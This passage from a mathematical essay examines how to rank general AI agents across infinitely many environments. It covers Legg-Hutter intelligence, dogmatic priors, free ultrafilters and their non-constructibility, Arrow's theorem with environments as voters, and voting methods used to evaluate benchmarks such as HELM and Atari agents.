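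To prove the second result, let $a$ be the AIXI's first action. Suppose an environment never gives any reward if the first action is $a$, and always gives the maximum reward otherwise. We form a new mixture by giving this environment a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$ and multiplying all the old weights by $\varepsilon$. The AIXI gets nothing from the new environment and at most $\varepsilon$ from the old mixture. Any agent that starts with a different action gets at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

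The other two results rely on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. To build this prior, they take any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and give a large weight to an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from the policy. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves like the original mixture, so the agent never sees evidence against this penalty. Leike and Hutter proved that following the policy is the only optimal choice as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a chosen threshold.

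Leike and Hutter call the machines behind such mixtures unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. One could require that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs using a short translation program. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, however, a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 1/1000 needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translating in the other direction takes more bits for a more complex policy, but a policy of doing nothing is very simple. The requirement also assumes we have already chosen the standard machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another. Leike and Hutter report that the method fails because the distribution it requires does not exist.

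### Symmetric machines

The measure's dependence on the choice of machine might be useful. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter suggest that different machines could measure different kinds of intelligence. If chess environments had the shortest programs, for example, the measure would mostly reflect skill at chess. This is reasonable for someone who knows which tasks matter, but it gives up on a single definition of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter wanted to keep when they rejected a discount parameter.

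The same paper proposes a way to narrow the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter allow negative rewards, so every environment has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. They call a machine symmetric if every computable environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. To build one, they take an ordinary machine and add a bit to the front of each program. If the bit is 0, the program runs as usual, and if it is 1, it runs with the sign of every reward reversed.

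If one agent behaves just like another, except that it treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards, then on a symmetric machine its score is the negative of the other's. In 2019, Alexander was sceptical that anyone would prove a nontrivial, uncontrived theorem of this sort about the Legg-Hutter measure.

Symmetry does block the trick with the first action. The environment that rewards every first action except $a$ has the same weight as its mirror image, and an agent can't tell them apart before it acts, so its rewards in the two cancel out.

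But a small initial reward is enough to get around this. For example, an environment could first give 0.01 points, then half a point if the agent plays 1, and nothing after that. In its mirror image, the agent first loses 0.01 points and then loses half a point if it plays 1. Agent P always plays 1 if its first reward is positive and always plays 0 otherwise, and agent Q does the reverse. Over the two environments together, P gains half a point and Q loses half a point. In a second pair of environments, where the half point depends on playing 0 instead of 1, Q gains and P loses. A symmetric machine can give almost all the weight to either pair, so whether P or Q ranks higher can depend on which symmetric machine is used. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* itself uses a symmetric machine dominated by one environment and its mirror image to show that no program can always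 determine whether an agent's score is positive or negative.

One could also require that renaming the actions never changes an environment's complexity, which Alexander and Hutter set as an exercise. P and Q would then tie. Alexander and Hutter propose the same requirement for observations, which would make the even and odd agents tie if there were finitely many numbers to observe, as in their model. Alexander's earlier model has infinitely many possible observations, so all the numbered environments would need the same positive weight, and the weights would have an infinite sum.

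### Conditions that lead to weights

Another defence of weights starts from conditions on rational choice. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) consider a decision-maker who is offered contracts. A contract is a list of payoffs, one for each possible outcome, with losses as negative numbers. When comparing two agents, the outcomes are environments and the payoffs are one agent's scores minus the other's. Preferring A to B, for example, means accepting the contract 1, −1, 1, −1, ….

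Sunehag and Hutter call a decision-maker rational if it meets four conditions:

1. Every contract is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. A contract is acceptable exactly when the contract with all its signs reversed is rejectable.
3. Adding acceptable contracts, or multiplying them by positive numbers, gives another acceptable contract.
4. A contract with no losses is acceptable, and a contract with a gain in every outcome is not rejectable.

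If there are finitely many outcomes, these conditions imply that each outcome has a weight, and that the decision-maker accepts a contract if the weighted sum of its payoffs is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. If there are infinitely many outcomes and the payoffs are bounded, the conditions still give each contract a value, and the value of two contracts together is the sum of their values. But this value need not be a weighted sum of the payoffs, because it may depend only on the payoffs far along the list of outcomes.

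Sunehag and Hutter exclude such cases with a continuity condition that they call monotonicity. A decision-maker is monotone if, for every contract, replacing all the payoffs after the first $j$ with 0 doesn't change its decision once $j$ is large enough. They prove that a rational, monotone decision-maker for bounded contracts must use non-negative weights with a finite sum. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it supports weighted sums in general without favouring Kolmogorov weights.

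A free ultrafilter does not satisfy monotonicity. Its winning blocs, the sets of environments whose agreement decides a comparison, are always infinite. A bounded list has limit $L$ along the ultrafilter if, for every positive tolerance, the environments whose entries are within that tolerance of $L$ form a winning bloc. For example, the limit of A's score list is 1 if the even-numbered environments are a winning bloc and 0 if the odd-numbered ones are.

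A decision-maker who values contracts by this limit rejects the contract −1, −1, −1, …, because its value is −1. But if we replace every payoff after the first $j$ with 0, the value becomes 0, however large $j$ is, and the decision-maker is indifferent. So no shortened contract leads to the same decision as the full one. Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about any valuation that extends the ordinary limit to all bounded lists, though they do not discuss ultrafilters.

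A free ultrafilter can meet the other four conditions. Suppose the decision-maker accepts a contract whenever the environments in which it loses nothing form a winning bloc, which amounts to comparing agents as Alexander does. For any set of environments, either the set or its complement is a winning bloc, so every contract is acceptable or rejectable. The intersection of two winning blocs is also a winning bloc, so the sum of two acceptable contracts is acceptable. Conditions 2 and 4 are easy to check. Accepting every contract whose limit is at least 0 would not work, because the contract 1, 1/2, 1/3, … has the limit 0 and would be rejectable even though it yields a gain in every outcome.

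The choice between weights and free ultrafilters therefore depends on whether monotonicity is desirable. We can test agents in only finitely many environments, which favours monotonicity because a large enough finite set of results then settles each comparison. But Alexander's complaint about simple environments is an objection to this same property, since the infinitely many remaining environments make no difference.

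A rational decision-maker can also combine a weighted sum with a limit along a free ultrafilter, for example by averaging them. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, if the even-numbered environments are a winning bloc, agent A would get 5/6 and B 1/6. If the odd-numbered ones are, A would get 1/3 and B 2/3. Such a rule is still not monotone, and someone must choose both the weights and the ultrafilter.

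## Winning blocs and ultrafilters

A comparator that ignores margins can rank agents by specifying which sets of environments are winning blocs. An agent that outperforms its opponent in every environment of a winning bloc ranks higher, whatever happens in the other environments. Alexander and Pedersen call winning blocs majorities, although these sets need not contain more than half of the environments.

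If the same collection of winning blocs is used for every pair of agents, one agent ranks above another exactly when the environments in which it outperforms the other form a winning bloc. Alexander and Pedersen impose four conditions on the collection and consider three of them fairly obvious. The same four conditions follow from Arrow's axioms for elections, by a theorem of the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann.

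### Three conditions taken from elections

The empty set must not be a winning bloc, since an agent that wins in no environment should not rank above its opponent.

Any set that contains a winning bloc must also be a winning bloc, because winning in more environments should never lower an agent's rank. The frequency rule violates this condition. Suppose an agent wins in two thirds of the environments, and then also in part of the remaining third, spread so unevenly that its share of wins never converges. It no longer has a limiting frequency, so the rule no longer ranks it above its opponent. A drawback of the condition is that a win can never count against an agent. Legg and Hutter's less intelligent player survives the thirteenth round by failing to notice a pattern, and that environment still counts in the player's favor.

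For every set of environments, either the set or its complement (all the other environments) must be a winning bloc. Alexander and Pedersen's reason is that if one of two candidates does not win an election, the other does. This reason leaves out ties, and a comparator may call two agents equal, but the claim still holds. To see why, suppose that neither $S$ nor its complement is a winning bloc. Every list of natural numbers is the score list of some agent, so we can choose three agents with the following scores.

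| Environments | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| In $S$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside $S$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

P and R each beat Q in $S$ and lose to it everywhere else. If neither $S$ nor its complement is enough to win, both agents tie with Q. Transitive equality would then make P and R equal, as with agents A, B and C earlier, although R outperforms P in every environment. A comparator that gives transitive verdicts and respects unanimous votes must therefore treat either $S$ or its complement as enough to win.

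The cost is an arbitrary decision, since nothing about the environments themselves favours the even-numbered ones over the odd-numbered ones, or the reverse.

### Why two winning blocs must share a winning bloc

The remaining condition is that the intersection of any two winning blocs must also be a winning bloc. Alexander and Pedersen call this highly counter-intuitive. Majority voting among three environments, for example, does not satisfy it. Environments 0 and 1 form a winning bloc, and so do 1 and 2, but the intersection contains only environment 1, which the other two can outvote.

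Alexander and Pedersen impose the condition to make the comparator transitive. If P outperforms Q throughout one winning bloc, and Q outperforms R throughout another, then P outperforms R wherever the two blocs overlap, so P ranks above R if the overlap is also a winning bloc.

This argument shows that the condition, together with the one about larger sets, is enough for transitivity. One can also prove that transitivity requires it. Let $S$ and $T$ be any two winning blocs, and let three agents have these scores:

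| Environments | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both $S$ and $T$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| In $S$ only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| In $T$ only | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| In neither | 0 | 1 | 2 |

P outscores Q in the first two rows, which make up $S$. Q outscores R in the first and third rows, which make up $T$. Both sets are winning blocs, so P ranks above Q and Q ranks above R. By transitivity, P ranks above R. But P outscores R only in the first row, which contains the environments in both $S$ and $T$, so those environments must form a winning bloc.

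The proof works however large $S$ and $T$ are, which is why demanding a larger majority did not get rid of cycles. Two sets that each contain 99 in 100 environments may share only 98 in 100, and intersecting them with more such sets can lower the share further.

The proof relies on using the same collection of winning blocs for every pair of agents. A weighted sum takes margins into account, so winning in a given set of environments may be enough for one pair of agents but not for another. It is transitive without meeting the condition, so someone who finds the condition too implausible can use a weighted sum instead, but then has to choose the weights.

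Closure under intersection also prevents a set and its complement from both being winning blocs, since their intersection is empty. The three conditions taken from elections do not rule this out, because they all hold if every infinite set is a winning bloc. In that case, the even agent A would rank above the odd agent B, and B above A.

Mathematicians call a collection that meets all four conditions an ultrafilter. Most of the obvious candidates fail:

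| Winning blocs | Empty set excluded | Larger sets included | Intersections included | Every set or its complement included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the set of all environments | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cofinite sets | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sets with limiting frequency 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sets with limiting frequency above ½ | yes | no | no | no |
| Infinite sets | yes | yes | no | yes |
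| Sets that contain environment 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The only ultrafilter in the table lets environment 0 decide everything.

### "Almost all" and "enough to win"

Alexander describes two ways to understand membership in an ultrafilter. One is that a member set contains almost all the environments. Closure under intersection then seems obvious, because if the exceptions to $S$ and the exceptions to $T$ are each negligible, they should still be negligible together. *Nonstandard Methods in Ramsey Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2017) makes the same point by calling the complement of a big set small, so that the union of two small sets is small. But under this reading it is odd that, for every set, either the set or its complement must belong to the ultrafilter, since neither the even numbers nor the odd numbers are almost all of the natural numbers.

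Alexander's other reading is that a set in the ultrafilter is a winning bloc in an election. It then seems obvious that either a set or its complement must belong to the ultrafilter, because somebody has to win. Closure under intersection becomes the odd condition, since two groups of voters may each be able to win an election but have few members in common.

Alexander finds it profound that the two readings can be reconciled without letting a single environment decide. The reconciliation is only partial, because "almost all" loses its usual meaning. If we divide the environments into finitely many parts, exactly one part is a winning bloc. Two parts cannot both be winning blocs, since their intersection is empty. If no part were a winning bloc, the complement of every part would be one, and so would the intersection of these complements, which is also empty.

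Grouping the environments by the remainder when each environment's number is divided by a million gives a million parts, one of which is a winning bloc. So for any ultrafilter, there is an agent that wins only in every millionth environment and still ranks above an opponent that wins in all the others.

### Principal and free ultrafilters

An ultrafilter is principal if some single environment is a winning bloc, and free if none is. If environment $n$ is a winning bloc by itself, then so is every set that contains $n$. A set that does not contain $n$ cannot be a winning bloc, because its complement contains $n$, and a set and its complement cannot both be winning blocs. The winning blocs are therefore exactly the sets that contain $n$, so comparing two agents means comparing their scores in environment $n$.

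Principal ultrafilters suit neither reading very well. In an election, the principal ultrafilter at $n$ would make environment $n$ a dictator. When an ultrafilter is read as a collection of large sets, *Nonstandard Methods in Ramsey Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* rejects principal ones because hardly anyone would call a set with one member large.

If there are finitely many environments, every ultrafilter is principal. This is because the environments can be divided into finitely many parts of one environment each, and exactly one of those parts must be a winning bloc. Anyone who applied the four conditions to a real test suite would therefore have to let one test decide every comparison. Alexander acknowledges that his approach would break down with a finite set of environments.

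With infinitely many environments, a free ultrafilter must contain every cofinite set, meaning every set that leaves out only finitely many environments. No single environment is a winning bloc, so removing any one environment from the full set leaves a winning bloc. Every cofinite set is the intersection of finitely many sets of this kind, so it must also be a winning bloc. *Nonstandard Analysis* proves this theorem for infinite sets in general. Conversely, if every cofinite set is a winning bloc, then no single environment can be one, because its complement is.

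Every cofinite set is a winning bloc under a free ultrafilter, so the ultrafilter agrees with the cofinite rule whenever that rule ranks two agents. It also gives a result when the cofinite rule does not. No finite set is a winning bloc, because its complement is cofinite. The intersection of finitely many winning blocs is always a winning bloc, but this can fail for infinitely many. For example, the sets that each leave out a single environment are all winning blocs, but no environment belongs to all of them. Transitivity needs only finite intersections, because it involves only two comparisons at a time.

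### Extending the cofinite sets

The usual proof that free ultrafilters exist starts with the cofinite sets and adds more winning blocs until every case is decided. *Generalized Brownian motion from a logical point of view* (2011) points out that the cofinite sets alone are not an ultrafilter, because an infinite set can be the union of two infinite sets, each of which leaves out infinitely many of the original set's members.

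Suppose we make the set of even numbers a winning bloc. To satisfy the other conditions, we must also add its intersection with each cofinite set, and every set that contains one of these intersections. The winning blocs are now the sets that contain all but finitely many of the even numbers. None of them is empty, so the enlarged collection is consistent, and agent A ranks above agent B. We could equally have chosen the odd numbers, which would have put B above A.

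The same step works for any undecided set $S$. If $S$ were disjoint from some existing winning bloc, the complement of $S$ would contain that bloc. The complement would then already be a winning bloc, and $S$ would not be undecided. So $S$ overlaps every existing winning bloc, and adding it never produces an empty intersection.

But many sets are still undecided, such as the multiples of 4. We can't decide them one by one, because there are too many sets of natural numbers to list as a first, a second, a third and so on. The proof therefore applies Zorn's lemma to all the collections that contain the cofinite sets and meet every condition except the one about complements. A chain is a family of these collections in which, of any two, one contains the other. An upper bound of a chain is a collection of the same kind that contains every collection in the chain. According to Zorn's lemma, if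 every chain has an upper bound, then some collection is maximal, which means that no other collection of this kind contains it.

The union of a chain is an upper bound. It does not contain the empty set, because no member of the chain does. If two sets belong to the union, some member of the chain contains both, and therefore their intersection. If a set belongs to the union, so do its supersets, because any member of the chain that contains the set also contains them. Zorn's lemma provides a maximal collection. This collection leaves no set undecided, because we could use an undecided set to extend it. It is therefore an ultrafilter, and it is free because it contains the cofinite sets. *Filters and Ultrafilters in Real Analysis* (2012) uses the same method to show that free ultrafilters exist.

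Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which lets us choose one member from each of infinitely many sets even without a rule for choosing. Most mathematicians accept this axiom. A weaker assumption, the ultrafilter lemma, is also enough. It says that every filter, a collection that needs to meet all the conditions except the one about complements, can be extended to an ultrafilter. Alfred Tarski first proved it in 1930, using choice. *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* (2022) notes that the axiom of choice implies the ultrafilter lemma, but not the reverse.

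Someone who distrusts the axiom of choice because of its strange consequences may also distrust the ultrafilter lemma, which is weaker but still implies the best known of them, the Banach–Tarski paradox. In this paradox, a solid ball is cut into finitely many pieces that can be reassembled into two balls of the original size.

### What it means that nobody can give an example

Alexander writes that it is impossible, in a sense one can make formal, to exhibit a free ultrafilter. Part of this sense is that mathematicians cannot prove that one exists from ZF, the standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. Solomon Feferman showed this by constructing a model of ZF, a mathematical world in which all these axioms hold, where every ultrafilter on the natural numbers is principal. Nor can anyone write down a definition and prove in ZF that it defines a free ultrafilter,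 since this would also prove existence.

*Spectra of uniformity* (Hayut and Karagila, 2017) gives a more general version of Feferman's argument, based on symmetry. The model contains infinitely many sets of natural numbers that follow no pattern, and each object in the model depends on only finitely many of them. Suppose the model also contained a free ultrafilter, and let $x$ be one of the patternless sets on which it does not depend. Either $x$ or its complement is a winning bloc. Suppose $x$ is. This must follow from finitely much information about the patternless sets, so it remains true if we reverse $x$ from some large number onwards, removing the numbers that were in $x$ and adding those that were not. The reversed set is then a winning bloc too, and so is the set of numbers it shares with $x$. But that set is finite, and a free ultrafilter has no finite winning blocs. The same argument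 applies if the complement of $x$ is the winning bloc.

Feferman's theorem concerns ultrafilters on the natural numbers, which Alexander uses because he puts the environments in a list. Alexander and Pedersen define ultrafilters directly on the set of environments, which may be much larger. The problem remains, because Andreas Blass showed that ZF is consistent with every ultrafilter on every set being principal.

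Free ultrafilters are also too irregular to have a measure, even if we accept the axiom of choice. *On the structure of measurable filters on a countable set* attributes this result to Wacław Sierpiński. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each environment and let $S$ be the set of environments whose coin lands heads. Suppose also that there is a probability that $S$ is a winning bloc. Because every cofinite set is a winning bloc, changing finitely many tosses doesn't affect whether $S$ is one, so by Kolmogorov's zero-one law the probability must be 0 or 1. But swapping heads and tails replaces $S$ with its complement, and exactly one of these two sets is a winning bloc, so the probability must be ½. This contradiction shows that there is no such probability.

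This means that if coin tosses decide which of two agents wins in each environment, the probability that the first ranks above the second is undefined. We can treat heads and tails as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Each winning bloc then corresponds to a real number, and the set of these numbers has no defined length, even under Lebesgue measure, the standard extension of length to complicated sets.

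Robert Solovay constructed a model of ZF in which every set of real numbers has a Lebesgue measure, so it contains no free ultrafilter on the natural numbers. The model still satisfies dependent choice, a limited form of choice that allows an endless sequence of choices where each depends on the previous ones. Dependent choice is enough for most of classical analysis but not for producing a free ultrafilter. Unlike Feferman, Solovay had to assume the consistency of an additional axiom about very large infinite sets.

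Non-measurability rules out the simplest kinds of definition. Schilhan (2019), in *Coanalytic Ultrafilter Bases*, notes that no analytic set can generate a free ultrafilter. The analytic sets include every set of real numbers that we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and so almost every set constructed explicitly in ordinary mathematics.

More complicated definitions can succeed under an additional axiom. Kurt Gödel described a universe of sets, $L$, built in stages by adding only sets definable from earlier stages. His axiom of constructibility, $V = L$, states that every set belongs to $L$. It implies the axiom of choice and provides a definable order in which every non-empty collection of sets has a first member. We can then define a particular free ultrafilter as the first one in this order. Kanovei and Shelah (2003), in *A definable nonstandard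 model of the reals*, mention the same solution for nonstandard models of the real numbers, which mathematicians often construct from free ultrafilters.

Schilhan gives a more explicit construction in $L$. He goes through the infinite sets of natural numbers in order and, for each one, adds the first suitable winning bloc that lies entirely inside the set or entirely outside it. The blocs he adds form a base, meaning the winning blocs are exactly the sets that contain one of them. He arranges the construction so that the base is the complement of an analytic set, which is about as simple as such a definition can be.

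Some free ultrafilters are therefore definable if $V = L$. This axiom is consistent with the standard axioms, if those are themselves consistent, so the standard axioms cannot prove that every free ultrafilter is undefinable. But a definition would not make the choice of ultrafilter any less arbitrary. Under $V = L$, we can define the first free ultrafilter that contains the set of even numbers, and just as easily the first that contains the set of odd numbers.

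Alexander suggests that his comparators partly vindicate scholars who believe intelligence cannot be defined, because every non-trivial comparator depends on a free ultrafilter that nobody can exhibit. But the difficulty comes from infinite lists of wins and losses, not from intelligence in particular. Alexander also applies the method to chess, using an infinite list of chess programs as opponents, with separate environments for playing white and black against each one. Ranking chess players this way also requires a free ultrafilter, but that is hardly a reason to think that skill at chess cannot be defined.

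## Arrow's theorem when the voters are environments

An ultrafilter turns wins and losses into a ranking, but other rules might too. The main argument that no other rule does comes from a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a rule combines these rankings into one. Here, we treat each environment as a voter that ranks the agents by their total rewards.

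### Arrow's conditions

Arrow considered elections with at least three candidates and asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

1. The rule gives a result for every profile, meaning every combination of rankings that the voters could submit.
2. The result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
3. If every voter ranks x above y, the result does too (unanimity).
4. The order of x and y in the result depends only on how each voter ranks x against y, and not on any other candidate (independence).

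Arrow proved that if there are finitely many voters, every such rule has a dictator, a voter whose preference for one candidate over another always prevails.

The results about winning blocs supply most of a proof. Suppose that the voters in a set $S$ rank x above y, everyone else ranks y above x, and the result puts x above y. By independence, x then ranks above y whenever the votes split in this way. Now add a third candidate, z:

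| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In $S$ | x, then y, then z |
| Outside $S$ | y first, then x and z in any order |

The result puts x above y because of how the votes split, and y above z because the voters are unanimous, so by transitivity it puts x above z. The voters outside $S$ could have ranked x and z in any order, so $S$ is enough to put x above z whatever the others do. If everyone instead ranks z above x, the same reasoning shows that $S$ is enough to put z above y. Repeating these two steps shows that a set of voters that prevails once against everyone else is a winning bloc for every pair of candidates.

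We already know that if the same sets win for every pair, transitivity and unanimity force the winning sets to form an ultrafilter. The score tables used in that proof can also be read as profiles of votes. With finitely many voters, every ultrafilter is principal, so one voter, Arrow's dictator, is a winning set alone.

### Benchmarks as elections

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing AI systems. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. It calls a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores, and ordinal if it uses only each task's ranking of the models. Arrow's theorem applies to ordinal benchmarks. HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, is ordinal because it ranks each model by how often it beats another model on a task.

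Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, to which they then add a fourth:

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, models 1 and 2 each win ten comparisons and model 3 wins seven, so models 1 and 2 tie. Adding model 4 doesn't change how any task ranks the other three, but model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16. (The paper lists 17 wins for model 1, an error that doesn't affect the order.) Model 4 breaks the tie even though it ranks below model 2 on every task, which violates independence.

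To restore independence, we could compare the models two at a time and prefer the one that wins on a majority of tasks. But in the same example, model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. This is a majority cycle, so the comparison is no longer transitive.

Zhang and Hardt looked for such instability in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They measured how much the tasks in each benchmark disagreed and how far irrelevant changes could move the models in the final ranking. For an ordinal benchmark, an irrelevant change means adding other models. For a cardinal one, it might mean adding random labels to a task, which shrinks the gaps between the models' scores on that task but preserves their order. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more were more sensitive to these changes. When Zhang and Hardt ranked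 the top fifth of the models on HELM's accuracy tests and then added the rest, the order of the top models changed.

Arrow's theorem guarantees that some profile of rankings causes trouble, but a given set of results may cause none. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) applied nine voting rules to eight reinforcement-learning agents, with 54 Atari games as the voters. The agents' ranking was different in every game. All nine rules still put Rainbow first, and Rainbow beat each of the other agents by majority vote. Across the rules, only A3C changed position relative to the other agents, finishing anywhere from second to fifth.

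The choice of rule mattered more when they ranked human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. They ranked the players using about 28,000 games and used the rankings to predict the results of 3,000 more. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a player beats by majority, gave the best predictions, ahead of the Elo ratings used in chess. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, did worse than Elo.

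Lanctot and colleagues prefer a method called maximal lotteries. It gives each candidate a probability of being chosen instead of ranking the candidates, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. The method sets the probabilities so that no other way of choosing a candidate, random or not, would be preferred on average when each preference is weighted by its margin of votes. In the nine-task example, models 1, 2 and 3 get probabilities of 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, and adding model 4 does not change them.

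To get a ranking, Lanctot and colleagues order the candidates with positive probability, remove them, and repeat the procedure with the rest. In the example, this ranks the models 1, 3, 2. Without model 1, however, model 2 would rank above model 3, so this ranking method violates independence.

One can also drop the condition that every profile is allowed. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Arrow* that this condition is unreasonable for benchmarks, because the voters' rankings tend to follow patterns. Their voters are metrics, such as accuracy, speed and answer length. They used HELM's results for 23 language models of the GPT-4 generation on 57 subjects, and in 51 of these they found three metrics that produced a majority cycle.

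Such cycles cannot occur if the rankings are single-peaked. This means that we can arrange the models in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then meets Arrow's other conditions without a dictator, as long as the number of voters is odd.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, and majority voting was transitive in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It was always transitive with three measures of accuracy, but 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. On OpenML, another collection of tests, majority voting produced a consistent ranking for only 40 of 80 datasets. Majority voting works best when the voters mostly agree, so it is less promising for a general-purpose agent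 that must face very different environments.

### Infinitely many voters and invisible dictators

The proof of Arrow's theorem uses the finite number of voters only in its last step, to show that the ultrafilter is principal. If there are infinitely many voters, the ultrafilter can be free, and then there is no dictator. Mihara, in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, credits Peter Fishburn (1970), among others, with proving that there are rules for infinitely many voters that satisfy Arrow's other conditions without a dictator.

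*Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (Kirman and Sondermann, 1972) connected these rules with ultrafilters. As Alexander states the theorem, every rule that meets the conditions determines exactly one ultrafilter, every ultrafilter comes from some such rule, and a rule is a dictatorship exactly when its ultrafilter is not free.

An ultrafilter does not fully determine the rule, because two agents may tie in every environment of a winning bloc. Alexander then calls the agents equal, but a rule that instead broke the tie with a second ultrafilter would still satisfy Arrow's conditions.

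When the ultrafilter is free, no real voter is a dictator, but the rule can still be understood as a dictatorship by an imaginary extra voter. This is the sense of "invisible dictators" in Kirman and Sondermann's title. The extra voter ranks x above y exactly when the real voters who do so form a winning bloc. The ultrafilter conditions make this ranking complete and transitive, and the result always agrees with it.

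We can also see this by looking for smaller and smaller winning blocs. Suppose the voters form a continuum, like the points on a line, and we divide them into finitely many groups of equal size. One of the groups is always a winning bloc, so with more groups we can find winning blocs as small as we like, but never a single voter.

In the numbered environments, the invisible dictator resembles an environment whose number is larger than every natural number. Alexander's objection to judging agents by a single environment doesn't apply to the invisible dictator, because an agent that ignores its observations makes the same first move in every numbered environment. The agent that repeats the number shown to it therefore does better in all but finitely many of them. The political objection is harder to answer, since an invisible dictator still overrules everyone else.

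The proofs by Fishburn and by Kirman and Sondermann do not construct a rule, but Mihara gives a concrete example. This is possible, even though nobody can prove from the ZF axioms that a particular free ultrafilter exists, because a rule that has to decide only countably many sets of voters needs less than a full ultrafilter.

Suppose we only want to compare programs that always choose an action. For any two of them, a third program can determine which one wins in numbered environment $n$. We therefore only need to decide which sets are winning blocs among those for which a program can tell whether any given environment belongs, and we can put these sets in a list. We start with all the environments and go through the list. At each set, if infinitely many of the remaining environments belong to it, we keep only those and count the set as a winning bloc. Otherwise, we keep only the environments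 that do not belong to it, and the set is not a winning bloc.

Infinitely many environments remain at every stage, so no finite set wins, and any two winning blocs overlap in a winning bloc. This defines a non-dictatorial rule for these programs without the axiom of choice. But no computer could carry out the rule, because no program can always determine whether infinitely many environments remain. Mihara also relies on an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer.

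### Whether margins should count

Arrow's voters submit rankings, whereas environments produce numbers. Alexander ignores the margins between scores because any environment has counterparts with the same rewards on a larger or smaller scale. This reason is not quite enough by itself, because a rule can use the size of each win and still be unaffected by scale. Suppose one agent scores 1 and 8 in two environments, and another scores 2 and 3. A rule that multiplies each agent's scores gives 8 and 6, so it ranks the first agent higher. Making one environment's rewards ten times as large multiplies both products by ten, so the ranking stays the same.

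An environment may also have a counterpart that adds a fixed bonus to every agent's score or subtracts a fixed penalty. For example, subtracting 1 point and then multiplying by 1,000 turns scores of 1 and 2 into 0 and 1,000. The right scale and bonus or penalty can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. So if a rule satisfies independence and gives the same result however each environment sets its scale and bonus, it can use only the order of the scores, and Arrow's theorem applies again. Amartya Sen studied rules for combining numerical votes in 1970. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) describes Sen's work as the closest relative of its own Arrow-type theorem for machine learning.

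Bounded rewards alone do not provide a common scale. If no total may exceed 1, as Legg and Hutter require, we cannot multiply an environment's rewards by 10,000 unless they are tiny to begin with, but we can still multiply them by 0.00001. For a common scale, we also have to rescale each environment's rewards so that the lowest possible total is 0 and the highest, or the limit that totals can approach, is 1. The numbered environments that pay $k/(k+1)$ points already have this scale.

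A margin then measures how much of the possible gain an agent achieved, which seems reasonable to compare. Without weights, adding these margins still assumes that the full range in one environment is worth as much as the full range in another. Many of the environments Alexander allows also have no highest total, so this scale does not apply to them.

In practice, researchers rarely know the highest possible score, so they use the best and worst scores among the agents they have tested. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues did this in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) for 20 agents in 54 Atari environments. They then set up a game in which one player chooses agents and the other chooses environments that are hard for those agents. The game's equilibrium gives each environment a weight, and an agent's rating is its weighted average score. This method, called Nash averaging, is meant to prevent redundant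 tasks from distorting the result. Under its weights, human players tied with the best agents.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, extended from votes to arbitrary numerical payoffs. Using numerical payoffs brings back the problem of scale. Lanctot and colleagues point out that, without rescaling, Nash averaging would put all the weight on skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000. After rescaling the scores of their eight agents, they found that only four of the 54 games had any weight. When they added a human and a random agent, four games again had all the weight, but only one was the same as before. So even with numerical scores, an agent's rating can depend on who else takes part.

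### Which votes environments can cast

Arrow's theorem also assumes that any combination of rankings can occur. In a footnote, Alexander notes that this fails for environments, because how an environment votes on one pair of agents restricts how it can vote on another. He therefore allows that solutions other than ultrafilters may exist, but conjectures that these restrictions would be hard to exploit.

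In the numbered environments, every profile can occur. Suppose we choose any ranking of three agents in each environment, with ties allowed. We can give the last agent 0 points, the next 1 and the first 2, with equal scores for ties. Some agent earns each resulting list of scores, so there are three agents with the chosen rankings. The same construction works for any finite number of agents, so the proof of Arrow's theorem applies with agents as the candidates. In these environments, any ordinal comparator that is transitive and respects unanimous votes must follow an ultrafilter, except possibly when two agents tie in every environment of a winning bloc.

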